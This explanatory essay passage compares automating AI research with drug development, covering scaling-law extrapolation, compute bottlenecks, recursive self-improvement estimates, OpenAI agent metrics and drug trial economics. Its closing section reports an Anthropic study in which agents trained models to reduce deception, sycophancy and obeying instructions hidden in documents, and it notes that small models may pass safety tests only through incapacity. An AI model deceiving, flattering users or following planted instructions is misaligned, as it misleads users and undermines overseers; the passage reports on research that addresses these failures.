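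The transformer is a poor example of an idea that small tests would miss, because a small test would have been enough to choose it over the LSTM. According to the fitted scaling laws, it already needed seven times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁶ operations, and it would lose only below about 10¹³, far less than any useful experiment uses. A single small test couldn't show how large the advantage would become, but a series of small models of increasing size could show that it was growing. Gundlach's final experiments took three days on eight chips that were already old.

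The change from the 2020 scaling advice to the Chinchilla law is a better example for the sceptic. The two recipes work almost equally well at 10²⁰ operations, so even careful small runs could easily have missed the difference. How well small runs can guide research depends on what share of future discoveries resemble the transformer rather than Chinchilla, and two cases are far too few to estimate that share.

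### Reinforcement learning and safety

All of this evidence concerns pretraining or ordinary training on examples. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from reinforcement learning, where methods for predicting large runs from small ones are less developed. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

A large public study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the curve that the study fitted as

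*r*(*C*) = *r*₀ + (*A* − *r*₀)/(1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

In this formula, *r* is the model's average reward (unrelated to predictive validity), *r*₀ is its starting reward, and *A* is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In the study, a curve fitted to the early part of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters closely predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000 chip-hours.

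Separating the ceiling from the speed matters because a method that learns quickly may stop improving sooner. In an invented example, two methods start at a score of 20% and have a *B* of 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and takes 3,000 hours to get halfway there from its starting score, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and takes 10,000 hours to get halfway. The first method leads by 35% to 29% after 3,000 hours but trails by 49% to 56% after 100,000 hours. The survey describes the same trade-off for longer answers and larger batches, which raise the ceiling but slow early progress.

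The study mainly predicts the later part of a run from the earlier part, which is a different problem from predicting a large model from a small one. Forethought points out that reinforcement learning works only if the model succeeds often enough. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has less than a 2% chance of containing a success to learn from. If it succeeds one time in ten, the chance is 81%. A training method could therefore fail completely in a small model and work well in a larger one.

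Some results outside language models are more promising. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted scaling laws in two simulated environments, including a game called Craftax, and predicted runs with up to 100 times more compute. The predictions worked much better with a version of Elo, the chess rating system, than with average reward, so the choice of measure made a large difference, as it does with language tests. But in Craftax the best model size didn't always rise with compute, so a simple trend could mislead even there.

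Safety is probably harder to predict from small runs than loss is. How a finished model responds to a dangerous request depends heavily on post-training, and a low loss only means that the model predicts text well, including harmful text. Lourie's group notes that errors accumulate when researchers predict performance across several stages of training, and that some abilities get worse as models grow.

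A small model can also pass a safety test because it isn't capable enough to fail. If it can't carry out long plans, it can't carry out a harmful long plan, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a more capable model will behave. Animal tests can similarly miss a toxic effect that depends on a process found only in humans, so drug researchers start Phase I trials with very low doses. An AI developer can likewise test partly trained versions of the large model as it becomes more capable, but by then the final run has already started.

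### Comparison with animal tests

Researchers can find out how the candidates they rejected after small training runs would have done in large ones, which is hardly ever possible with animal tests. Magnusson's group trained large models on all 25 datasets, including the bad ones, so it could measure how often the small models' results correctly predicted the large models' results. Drug companies can't test rejected drugs on patients this way, so AI researchers are in a much better position to discover which tests are poor and replace them.

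This advantage gets smaller near the frontier. A company that can afford only one run of 10²⁶ operations trains the version it thinks best. It then learns whether it predicted that model's loss correctly, but not whether another version would have done better. The public comparisons that could test such choices involve far smaller models.

Small runs also resemble animal tests more closely when developers combine many changes. Gundlach's group multiplied the gains from each of its inventions and expected a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but combining them gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Ten ideas that each pass a small test may therefore add much less to a final run than the tests suggest. Developers can also test the combination in a small model, but that still assumes the changes interact the same way in a larger one.

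Well-tuned small runs seem to be considerably better guides to choosing a network design than most animal tests are to choosing a drug. They are also good guides to choosing data when the large run is not much larger, but doubtful ones when it is far larger. There is much less reason to think that they do better than a mediocre animal model at predicting the results of reinforcement learning, individual abilities or safety.

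The human body also stays the same, so a good animal model remains good, whereas the largest training runs keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has risen about 4.1-fold a year, which is more than a thousandfold in five years. A test run close enough to the frontier today would soon be too small, so a laboratory has to scale up its test runs just as fast to keep them equally close.

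## How far research labour can make up for scarce compute

If AI systems learn to do a researcher's job, a company could soon have the equivalent of thousands or even millions of researchers, but its supply of chips would grow much more slowly.

The bottleneck argument assumes that labour cannot replace the resources used in the last stage. For AI, economists have expressed how far labour can replace them as a number they can try to estimate.

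### A ceiling on speed

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of algorithmic progress, *K* is the compute available for research and *L* is research labour, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight on compute is α, so at today's amounts, 1% more compute raises the pace by about α%. The parameter ρ determines how well compute and labour can replace each other.

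Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero, just as 1/*L* does when ρ is −1. The labour term disappears, and the pace approaches

*Y* = α^(1/ρ)

No amount of labour can push progress beyond this ceiling. If ρ is 0, the function becomes *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α), and there is no ceiling. The table gives the pace of progress for α = 0.5, with compute fixed.

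| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

The second column is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarcer input limits output.

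The four rows differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but by a factor of more than 150 with 100,000 times the labour. We can therefore learn little from modest changes in staffing about what would happen after full automation.

The ceiling also depends on α, which equals compute's share of research spending for a company that minimises its costs. In the budgets described earlier, that share was about 59% for Anthropic and 72% for Z.ai. If ρ is −0.4, the ceiling falls from about 6 to 3.8 with Anthropic's share and to 2.3 with Z.ai's.

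The ceiling limits the pace of progress, not how far it can go. A laboratory working at six times today's speed would do six years' research in one year. But ideas usually get harder to find, so a laboratory that has reached its ceiling would slow down.

### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected figures on headcount, wages, chip prices and training compute from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

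Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should therefore use much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. Whitfill and Wu fitted a line relating the logarithm of research compute per employee to the logarithm of wages divided by the price of compute, and the slope of that line is σ.

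One estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and compute is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. If that is right, a shortage of compute would not set an upper limit on progress.

As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute in the production function with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. With this change, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

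The same data can give opposite answers depending on whether we measure research in compute or in near-frontier experiments. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, while research compute per employee and the size of the largest training run both grow a hundredfold. Measured in compute, a tenfold price change has led to a hundredfold change in compute per employee, so σ is 2. But a near-frontier experiment now takes a hundred times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. Companies still run the same number of these experiments per employee despite the tenfold price rise, so by this measure σ is 0.

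The two models therefore differ on whether the important input became cheaper or more expensive. The price data can't show which is right, because the answer depends on what researchers can learn from small experiments.

The data also have a serious gap, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio were constant. But the assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run, so only headcount can vary with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and they estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

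They repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they estimated σ at 2.30 in the baseline model and −0.01 in the second. Another way of calculating compute prices lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements in that model too. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 gives a ceiling of around 300 times today's pace, a much weaker limit than the second model implies.

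Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings "inconclusive". They propose randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck

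Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research needs both thought and data from experiments, and that more of one can't fully make up for a lack of the other. If so, AI systems could speed up their own development only until compute ran short. After that, companies would have to make and install more chips. AI could speed this up too, but only if it were used throughout the chip industry and probably in much of the wider economy.

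Among kinds of software, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest algorithmic progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This is some evidence that ideas alone are not enough for such rapid progress, because if they were, some fields with little compute should have kept up.

Evidence from other industries also suggests a limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If the same value held in AI research, a self-accelerating process would stop before algorithms became ten times as efficient. Researchers have also automated much of their own work, using programming libraries, laboratory equipment and, recently, language models that write code. Progress did not explode as a result, which is what one would expect if the remaining tasks held everything back.

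People who build AI models often agree that compute is the main constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers to imagine advanced AI helping with their work. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main obstacle to faster progress. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times more compute would make the programme about five times faster.

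If that guess is right and ρ is −0.4, α must be about 0.79, and unlimited labour would speed up progress only 1.8-fold. Even with a ρ of 0, ten times the labour would double the pace. But the guess was informal and probably includes the benefit of training larger models as well as faster research.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is weak and doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more. The growth rates suggest that compute matters for algorithmic progress, but they don't show how far labour could replace it. The manufacturing estimate may be too pessimistic for AI, because researchers can sometimes design a smaller experiment, while better planning can't remove a factory's need for a machine. If research tasks are strong complements, automating some of them would bring only small gains until AI could do the rest as well. The modest results so far are therefore compatible with a large acceleration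 later.

### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson's 2025 paper for Forethought is partly a reply to Epoch AI. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100, but he doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies gradually adapt their methods to the inputs they have, which automated researchers might do in days.

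The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed what would happen if everyone in their field were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. This is a good reason to count a brilliant researcher as many ordinary ones, which makes *L* larger in the production function, but no increase in *L* can raise output above the ceiling. Greater intelligence removes the limit only if it changes how much compute research needs.

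Better algorithms are one way research labour could make up for scarce compute. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a given model, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu point out that an algorithm that reduces the compute needed for experiments also makes the largest training run more powerful. If experiments have to stay close to the frontier, the laboratory can run no more of them than before. It could run more by leaving its best models as they are and studying them with less compute, but it would then learn less about how to build stronger ones.

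Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which this kind of progress stops completely. Suppose a model's capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help until *A* reaches *T*, after which capability stays at *T*² until the laboratory gets more compute. This case exaggerates the finding that some inventions save much more compute in large runs than in small ones.

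But researchers may have found so many inventions of this kind because their runs were growing. Researchers have little reason to look for ideas that need more compute than they will ever have. If compute stopped growing, automated researchers could look for ways to improve small runs instead, as academic laboratories already do.

Davidson also argues that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this has the same effect as buying chips. If researchers can learn from runs at a thousandth of frontier size what they used to learn from runs at a hundredth, the same compute allows ten times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to extrapolate as constant, so their estimate of σ omits this way of substituting labour for compute. As the previous section showed, small runs can already be good guides to network design,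 but they are much less useful for reinforcement learning.

Over the past decade, according to Forethought, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. Progress should have slowed down if it depended on these experiments, but it didn't.

Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues roughly agree with this. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the total capacity of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of near-frontier runs the world's chips can support falls by roughly a quarter every year. But a company can avoid this decline by buying a larger share of the chips, and the companies that make most of the progress may have done so.

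A bigger problem is that total compute grew throughout the decade. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that compute and software improved together, so gains that researchers attribute to better software may have depended on more compute. The history is good evidence that progress can continue while near-frontier experiments become scarcer, but no leading laboratory's total compute has stopped growing, so the history is little guide to what would happen if it did.

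Davidson considers a limit below ten times today's pace implausible, given how much unlimited labour could do to improve experiments and stop bad ones early. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports a similar view with a thought experiment. If you expect a laboratory with today's compute but fewer researchers and less time to make much less progress than a real laboratory, you should also expect a laboratory with today's compute and many fast automated researchers to make much more.

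But cutting labour can slow progress more than adding labour speeds it up. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, cutting labour to a tenth makes progress about four times slower, while raising it tenfold makes progress only 2.4 times faster. Companies' own choices could explain why the gains start to shrink at today's staffing levels. They decide how many people to hire and how many chips to buy, and if labour were still much more useful per dollar than compute, they should already have hired more researchers.

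Finally, there may be several ways to improve AI, and a laboratory needs only one that doesn't require much compute. It could write better software around existing models, for example, or have models produce training data for their successors. This is a strong argument against the view that a compute shortage would stop all progress. Whether it also supports a long acceleration depends on how much these methods can improve AI.

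Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so compute would limit an acceleration only in its later stages. The table above suggests that the limit would matter sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, the pace would be 32 times today's if ρ is 0, but 10 times if ρ is −0.2. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that algorithms will at some point improve enough within a year to match a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, without any new hardware.

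### How much each new model has to help

Without needing to choose a value for ρ, Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it keeps getting faster even if outside inputs such as staff and compute stay the same. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to research effort, which produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if this loop is strong enough.

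They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Past models suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so doubling the effort should eventually double the efficiency. The unknown is how much each extra point adds to research effort. The condition is

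1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1

where *x* is the proportional gain in research effort per point, 1 is the return to research effort, and 6.5 is the number of points gained per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency. So *x* has to be above about 0.15.

To keep the growth rate from falling, each point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%, so that 4.5 points roughly double research effort.

To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of the earlier model had found no clear productivity gain from AI, while Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold, and the acceleration would fade.

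Even 9% is probably too high for this period. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate of how much AI helps with their work, and research also needs compute. If labour has half the weight in the production function and ρ is 0, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, a gain of about 4% per point.

But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the threshold would fall by roughly half to 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. On the other hand, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If that extra effort hasn't brought equally fast progress, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

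The estimate of 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since found that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) mentions informal staff reports of a twelvefold productivity gain. If the gain rose from fourfold to twelvefold while the index rose by fewer than about seven points, the latest models would have passed the 15% threshold.

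These reports have the same weakness as the older survey, because a person who works twelve times as fast doesn't get twelve times as many chips. O'Shei argues that faster coding mainly shifts the pressure to hardware and checking results. The doubled pace also doesn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself without more compute or staff.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration by drawing growth rates and other inputs at random from the ranges in published estimates. The acceleration occurred in 49% of the draws. But the model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and for training. It therefore shows how close AI may be to an acceleration if only the supply of research labour matters, and a compute bottleneck would lower the figure.

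### Growth spurts

AI won't speed up every part of research equally. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could produce a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

Suppose training a model takes two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If their compute costs add up, overall efficiency *A* is given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

where *A*₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve and *A*₂ that of the other. If both start at 2, *A* is 1. Making the second process ten times as efficient raises *A* to 1.8, and making it infinitely efficient raises *A* only to 2. At first, a 1% improvement in *A*₂ raises *A* by 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, it raises *A* by only 0.09%. The feedback loop can therefore be strong enough to sustain itself at the start and far too weak later.

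A spurt can also end because a process is close to its best possible performance. If the low-level code that runs on the chips uses 50% of their capacity, improving it can at most double its efficiency.

AI will probably help most where researchers can check results with little compute. Making a finished model run faster is one example, since a short test shows whether a change worked. Finding out whether a new network design will still be better at full scale takes much more compute. If this is right, automation would quickly use up the gains that need only small tests, and further progress would depend on the ideas that need large ones. Drug companies had a similar experience when laboratory work became far more productive but trials did not.

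Some evidence already suggests that agents run out of easy improvements. METR (2026) found that AI agents do better than people on small research budgets but worse on large ones, because the returns to spending more on agents fall faster. In one test, which involved speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, human contributors needed an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents found their first gains cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, and METR expects that agents will eventually keep up with people at any budget.

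The acceleration could continue after a spurt. More capable models might learn to help with the other process too, and the money from the spurt could pay for more compute. Even a temporary acceleration could change a great deal if it lasted long enough to produce much more powerful systems.

### Waiting for patients

In drug trials, the scarce inputs are patients and time. Spending more to enrol more patients can shorten a trial somewhat. Suppose researchers can compare two treatments only after 300 patients have had a heart attack, and 10% of those who haven't had one do so each year (invented figures). Reaching 300 takes a little over three years with 1,000 patients and one year with 3,000.

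This works only if the drug takes effect quickly. If it needs two years to protect patients, a one-year trial will find no benefit however many people take part. It will also miss side effects that appear only after several years of treatment. The osteoporosis trials described earlier often enrol more than 10,000 people and still follow them for three to five years. More research labour helps even less, because researchers can't deduce the missing years of data. In the production function, σ between labour and follow-up is close to zero.

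AI companies also face waiting times. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but each run still has to do these calculations in order. Researchers also need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. A million automated researchers starting at the same time would duplicate much of each other's work. This limits how many a laboratory can use at once, and the production function omits that limit.

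But better technology can raise this limit. Faster chips shorten each experiment, and better tools for dividing up work let more researchers contribute. Trammell therefore thinks the outcome depends on whether such tools improve as quickly as the number of automated researchers grows, a question hardly anyone has studied.

An AI company can also use revenue from better models to buy more compute, an effect that Cunningham and colleagues include in a fuller version of their model. Adding compute takes longer than improving software because someone has to build the chips and data centres, but it means the shortage is temporary. A successful drug company can likewise pay for more trials, but it can't shorten the five years needed to measure a drug's five-year effects.

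## What automating the early stages has done so far

Drug companies made their laboratory work far more productive decades ago, so their history is a long test of whether faster early research speeds up the whole process. AI companies have only recently begun to hand large amounts of research to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, but some have already published measurements.

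### Faster screening and fewer drugs per dollar

In 2012, the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling around 80-fold after inflation. They named the trend "Eroom's law", with "Moore" spelled backwards, because computer chips had improved exponentially over the same decades. As The Century of Biology points out, drugs became more expensive to develop even as DNA sequencing and many other research tools became much cheaper.

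Scannell's group offered four explanations. A new drug has to beat good older drugs, many of which are now cheap. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies tended to respond to competition by spending more. They also relied too heavily on mass screening. Scannell developed this last explanation in his later work on predictive validity.

Teslo and The Century of Biology put more weight on the cost of trials. George Yancopoulos, a founder of the drug company Regeneron, says the cost per patient in a trial was $10,000 when the company started in 1988 and can now reach $500,000. That is nearly a twentyfold increase after inflation, although the newer figure is for expensive trials.

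All this could have caused the decline even if laboratory methods had improved enormously. By the cost figures given earlier, if laboratory work cost nothing, companies could develop 44% more drugs on the same budget. At the rate of decline in Eroom's law, that gain would disappear in less than five years. So the trend doesn't show that faster screening was useless. The number of drugs per dollar might have fallen even faster without it, but its gains were clearly too small to outweigh everything else.

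Researchers disagree about whether the decline has ended. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues argued in 2020 that it had stopped around 2010. They attributed this partly to better genetic evidence about drug targets and partly to companies moving towards rare diseases and cancers, where regulators often accept smaller trials. If they are right, some of the improvement came from a cheaper last stage. But according to The Century of Biology, Scannell has more recently shown that the decline continues.

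The newsletter's author, who invests in young biotech companies, thinks there has been progress that the industry average doesn't show. Small companies often sell a drug before Phase III, and laboratory work makes up about 30% of spending through the end of Phase II. Better laboratory tools could therefore help these companies a lot while hardly changing the total cost of an approved drug. Patients benefit only if a larger company then pays for Phase III.

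### Drugs designed with AI

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues counted the clinical results of drugs from biotech companies built around AI. Of the 24 drugs that had finished Phase I, 21 had succeeded (88%), and of the 10 that had finished Phase II, 4 had succeeded (40%). Citeline's rates for the whole industry, given earlier, are 47% for Phase I and 28% for Phase II.

Ten drugs are too few to show an advantage in Phase II. If each had only the industry's 28% chance of success, at least four would still succeed about 30% of the time. The Phase I result is too good to be luck, but AI may not be the only reason. Companies decide for themselves whether a drug did well enough in Phase I to advance, and a young company with one or two drugs has strong reasons to advance them.

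*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a more careful comparison that IQVIA has since made. IQVIA's researchers verified that each AI-enabled programme had used AI, and compared small companies' AI-enabled programmes with other programmes from similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I, a substantially higher share than in the other group. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few AI-enabled programmes have been through Phase III to compare.

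Roland considers the Phase II result encouraging, because if AI had just pushed weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed afterwards. But the group of AI-enabled programmes is small, so its true Phase II rate could be somewhat worse than the other group's without the data showing it. Companies also chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have had more money, better staff or easier targets.

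The difference between the phases makes sense if AI mainly improves the molecule. Most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule against a known target. Good design can make a drug safer and help the body absorb it, which matters in Phase I. But good design doesn't help if the target is unimportant for the disease, which researchers usually find out in Phase II or later.

Passing Phase I more often would reduce trial spending only modestly. If every programme had a 75% chance of passing Phase I and Citeline's other rates stayed the same, the likelihood of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%, and companies would need about 9 programmes per approval instead of 15. However, they would still need about seven Phase II programmes and two Phase III programmes. At the trial costs used earlier, they would spend only about 11% less on trials per approval.

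The most advanced test of AI in both roles is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In a Phase II trial published in 2025, 71 patients in China took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Researchers measured how much air the patients could breathe out after a deep breath, an amount that falls as the disease gets worse.

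Among the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day, this volume rose by an average of 98 ml (95% confidence interval 11 to 186). Among the 17 on placebo, it fell by an average of 20 ml (−116 to 76). The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. This was also the best result among the three doses, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Still, the result was promising enough to justify a larger trial. Insilico gave the drug to the first Phase III patient on September 9, 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

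### Whether better drugs would mean shorter trials

Rentosertib's history so far suggests that AI saves time mainly in the laboratory. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from a target to a chosen molecule, which is fast. But the drug took 55 months to get from the start of Phase I, in February 2022, to Phase III, compared with an average of 50 months in DiMasi and colleagues' study.

One drug can't settle whether Amodei's forecast of one-year trials is realistic. Teslo's main objection, described earlier, is that a drug's chance of success doesn't affect how long its trial takes. This is true if "better" means more certain to work, but a drug can also be better by having a larger effect, and researchers need less data to detect a larger effect. In a trial that compares two equal groups by counting events such as heart attacks, the number of events needed is approximately

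events = 31.4/(ln *h*)²

where *h* is the hazard ratio, the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on the comparison treatment. The formula assumes the usual 5% significance level and gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A drug that cuts the rate by 20% needs about 630 events, while one that halves it needs only about 65. The trial can then enrol far fewer patients or end much sooner.

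Teslo acknowledges that companies can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but doesn't think this solves the general problem. She is probably right for many diseases. AI might make researchers almost certain that a drug works, but if the drug cuts the event rate by only 20%, a trial would still need 630 events to confirm it. A larger effect also wouldn't remove the wait for slow benefits and late side effects described in the previous section.

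She thinks that institutions cause much of the delay. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density accepted as an outcome for osteoporosis trials, partly because the data were scattered among companies and nobody had much reason to pay for the work. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified. Industry leaders told her informally that this lets trials start about twice as fast as in the United States.

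AI can help with some of this work by drafting applications, choosing trial sites and matching patients to trials. But Teslo expects the savings to be small without regulatory reform, and expects investors to favour diseases with quick outcomes, such as cancer. In that case, AI could produce many more good drug candidates for diseases with slow outcomes without producing many more treatments.

### OpenAI's measurements of its research

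By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people had worked. Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. An agent can spend a day on an idea that doesn't work, and several agents can duplicate each other's work.

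OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per person running them, which in August 2026 reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of agents, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly. If a company doubles its chips, each researcher can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from AI.

Even if agents caused the whole increase in experiments, progress may not have grown as much, because an experiment helps only if researchers learn something useful from it. OpenAI's November report lists experiments under "outputs", next to lines of code and a capability index, but they are an input to progress. Counting lines of code has the same problem. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and adds that this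 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The best evidence would come from giving teams equal compute and letting only some of them use agents. No laboratory has published such a comparison, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the extra activity depends on extra chips.

OpenAI's success rates are better evidence of what agents can do. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These are large improvements in seven months, but agents still fail at most tasks of either length without help.

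Staff choose which tasks to give to an agent, so the tasks are not a random sample of research. Staff may have learned which tasks agents do well, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. They may also have started to delegate harder work, which would lower the rate. For the analysis it published in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed, and it left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

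Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's data with forecasts based on benchmarks. By his reconstruction, benchmark trends implied that the best agents in September 2026 should succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about 27 hours. In OpenAI's data, the task length was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is much messier.

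Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. Monitoring is part of the last stage, so automation isn't confined to early experiments. But automating it may not save much time, since Meta's Llama 3 run was already doing useful training more than 90% of the time.

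People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and thinks compute may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Agents also add to the demand for compute. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

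### Automated alignment research at Anthropic

Anthropic has tested agents on alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

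Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method. It applied the method to an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, using one chip for about 30 minutes. A separate program tested the trained model and returned a score, and the agent tried again.

The score was based on how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

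share of the gap closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

The agents tried to close as much as possible of the gap between a model's original score and 100% on each of three to five tests. Raising a score from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. They aimed to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the score on even one test doesn't improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on just one. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

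The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't revise their ideas based on results. The agents' winning method was also the best of about 150, so some of its lead was probably luck.

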